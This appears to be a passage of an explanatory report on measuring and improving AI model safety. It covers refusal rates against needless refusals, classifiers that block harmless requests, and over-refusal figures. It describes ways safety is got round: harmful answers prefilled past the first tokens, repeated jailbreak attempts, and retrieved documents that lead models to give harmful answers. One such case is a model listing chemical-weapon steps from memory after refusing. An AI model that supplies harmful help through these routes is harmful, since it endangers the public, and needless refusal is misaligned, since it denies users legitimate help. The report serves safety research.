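| The maximum dose on the leaflet, signs of an overdose and whom to call | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same, plus the amount likely to be fatal | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The limited answer has the highest score, and it serves most of the 980 customers with harmless reasons without giving the other 20 what they want. But multiplying the scores doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring answer follows the policy. If the grader rated the fatal amount as a minor violation and gave the third answer a safety score of 0.8, that answer would have the highest overall score, 0.72. The method therefore depends on how accurately the grader rates the seriousness of each detail.

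Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade four answers to each. The new training made answers to ambiguous requests safer but left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests.

The helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of this gain probably comes from how the scale scores refusals, because a flat refusal scores 1 while a refusal with safety advice or suitable alternatives can score 2 or 3. The gain does not mean that the model gave more help with the malicious goal.

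People also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The table shows the share of answers they rated safe and how often they found each model's answer the more helpful of the two.

| Comparison | Model | Rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different safety training | Trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| | Trained to limit content | 90% | 53% |
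| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. However, the models differ in much more than their safety training. OpenAI developed both the method and the tests, although the human reviewers' results were in the same direction as the automatic grades.

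*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Results reported by developers in 2026

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so a safety score should be reported with the rate at which the model refuses harmless ones. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke its rules and refused 0.08% of harmless ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, the figures were 99.78% and 0.23%.

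The trade-off between harmful answers and needless refusals depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a model receives a million requests on sensitive subjects, of which 1% are harmful. At Opus 4.1's rates, it would give 124 harmful answers and 792 needless refusals; at Opus 4.5's rates, 22 and 2,277. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because the prompts in such tests do not represent ordinary use and may change between models.

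Newer models do not always score higher on tests with harmful requests. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of such requests, about 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI tests its models on hard cases from real conversations, many of which its earlier models handled badly. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers to 95.9% of these prompts about violent wrongdoing and 99.7% of those about nonviolent wrongdoing.

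OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a chart in which Astra is both safer on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones than earlier models. The table gives both kinds of result for four models released in 2026.

| Model | Reported by | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, in coding tests related to cybersecurity | Anthropic | Refuses much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 | Refuses more often than Sonnet 4.6 |
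| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | High rate of harmless responses to single requests | Among the lowest refusal rates of recent models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity safeguards | OpenAI | Safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before | Safeguards can obstruct legitimate users |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | As safe as GPT-5.6 Sol or safer in every safety test | Fewer needless refusals and judgemental caveats |

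Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show the trade-off between the two errors, while Astra shows that better training can reduce both at once. In the example of the 1,000 customers, a model would do this by distinguishing the 20 from the 980 more accurately, or by writing answers that are safe for all of them. Either improvement can later be lost. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for high-risk requests after their resistance to manipulation had declined.

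Each company writes its own policy and chooses its own prompts, so a percentage from Anthropic is not comparable with one from OpenAI. Independent tests can help people compare models. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one by Artificial Analysis that checks whether models still refuse when users try to get round their refusals.

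### Safety training that affects only the first few words

A model can pass such tests even if its training has changed little more than how it begins an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each token of an answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

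The first tokens of a reply largely determine what follows. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing it to begin with a refusal phrase reduced that rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

The probability of a harmful answer is a product, like that of any other text:

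P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token)

Suppose the first token of a harmful answer is 50% likely, and the rest is 90% likely to follow it. The whole answer then has a probability of 45%. If training cuts the first probability to 0.1% but doesn't change the second, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.09%. The model will look very safe in an ordinary test, but if it produces that first token, the rest is still 90% likely to follow.

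Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example answers don't start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once almost never writes the later part of a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalized for it.

To remedy this, Qi and colleagues trained the model on these unnatural examples. They fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model learned to stop partway through and refuse. They also included ordinary requests with the model's earlier answers to preserve its other abilities.

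When given an answer that already contained 40 harmful tokens, the original model continued it harmfully in 57.0% of cases and the retrained model in 4.5%. The retrained model did only slightly worse on a general test, where a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original. Shallow training may also help explain why later fine-tuning can so easily weaken a model's safety.

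Later work has extended the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, its staged training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, on average across three models.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models may still recognise harm after starting a harmful answer. Its method inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then examines the model's internal state at that point. Signs that the model recognised the text as harmful were much clearer there than in the words it had just written, and grew stronger as the answer went on. If models do recognise the harm, part of the problem is that they do not act on it.

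### Filters outside the model

Determined users still get past refusals. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of manipulated requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who fails once can try again. If attempts were independent, a model that refused 91.5% of them would refuse ten in a row only 41% of the time. The prompts in such tests are deliberately difficult, and real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a refusal rate for single requests can be misleading. For this reason, one of OpenAI's tests counts a model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt.

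Developers add classifiers, separate programs that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. OpenAI recommends its gpt-oss-safeguard models for classifying text against a policy the developer supplies. A classifier can block an answer when the main model fails to refuse a request. If the model answers 8.5% of harmful requests and the classifier independently catches 90% of those answers, 0.85% get through. The figure will be higher if the same requests tend to get past both.

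OpenAI also looks for misuse after it has happened and acts against the users responsible. This review can reveal a pattern across conversations that each look harmless on their own.

Classifiers also make both kinds of error. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests because it had chosen a wider safety margin to account for the model's greater cybersecurity skills. They blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than Claude Opus 5's. OpenAI lets users retry a request on a less capable model if GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block it.

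Because these filters are separate from the model, a developer can vary them without retraining it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A security researcher may need an answer that would be too risky to give to everyone.

### How retrieved documents affect safety

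*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether grounding a model in harmless documents makes its answers safer, using eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question once without documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question, plus an instruction to use only those paragraphs. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answers were safe.

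Eight of the eleven models gave substantially more unsafe answers when given documents. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for six of the models. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by how often each kind of document set appeared.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document | All questions with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
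| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 | 37.1 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but only 5.3% of the document sets contained one. Llama 3 gave unsafe answers 9.2% of the time with documents, and the sets without an unsafe document accounted for 7.5 of those 9.2 percentage points (0.947 × 7.9). Its rate on these sets was 7.9%, so removing every unsafe document would have lowered its overall rate only to 7.9%, far above the 0.3% it had without documents.

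An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers based on safe documents and found that some models had used harmless information for harmful purposes. For example, one model used a document about how police follow vehicles with GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, models ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful material from their training.

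Even a single document could markedly change a model's behaviour, and more documents generally made unsafe answers more likely. The researchers suspect this happens because safety training mostly uses requests without documents. Summarising sources is a different task, so the model may prioritise being helpful and not recognise the request as one it should refuse.

Gemma was an exception because it used documents poorly. In a separate test on harmless questions, it refused 22.2% and answered only 42.5% correctly, so its low rate of unsafe answers is not evidence of good judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of the eleven models on those questions and still gave few unsafe answers, which shows that a model can use documents well without becoming much less safe.

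The models also received different instructions with and without documents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the documents. A later study, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), addresses this by varying which documents the models receive. It asked five small open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, with no documents, a set that included the answer, documents on the same subject without the answer, or unrelated documents. The table shows the percentage of questions for which a model gave the harmful information correctly.

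| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same subject, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Grounding thus made the models more accurate on harmful questions too, where developers want the opposite. Accuracy is only an approximate measure of harm, and three automatic safety judges, deciding by majority, flagged fewer answers than these figures suggest. But the judges also found that every model produced the largest number of harmful answers when the documents included the answer.

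The results only partly support An and colleagues' finding about safe documents. When the documents covered the same subject without giving the answer, only Qwen gave harmful answers clearly more often than it did without documents. Phi's rate rose slightly but stayed very low, and the other three models' rates stayed the same or fell. In one case, Qwen refused to answer a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With related documents, it noted that they did not contain the answer and then listed steps from memory.

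The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used only factual questions, while An and colleagues' test included requests to write harmful content. In one case, a model turned a document about countering climate change denial into a speech promoting that denial. A test limited to factual questions would miss this kind of failure.

Unrelated documents produced the fewest harmful answers, so a longer input does not by itself make a model unsafe. But many of the refusals with these documents were for lack of information. When asked about a way to cause fatal car accidents, Phi-4 without documents refused on safety grounds and suggested where to seek help. With documents about gardening, it replied only that they did not cover the subject. A developer who counts both replies as equally safe could be misled, because the model that gave the second reply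 may give a harmful answer once the search finds a relevant document.

Neither study included current commercial models, so the size of the effect in those models is uncertain. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided them because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of use. A developer can measure the effect by repeating the safety tests with the documents and instructions that the finished system will use. If harmful answers increase, screening the documents will help with questions that they answer directly, but only a check on the finished answer can catch harmful content that the model adds from memory.
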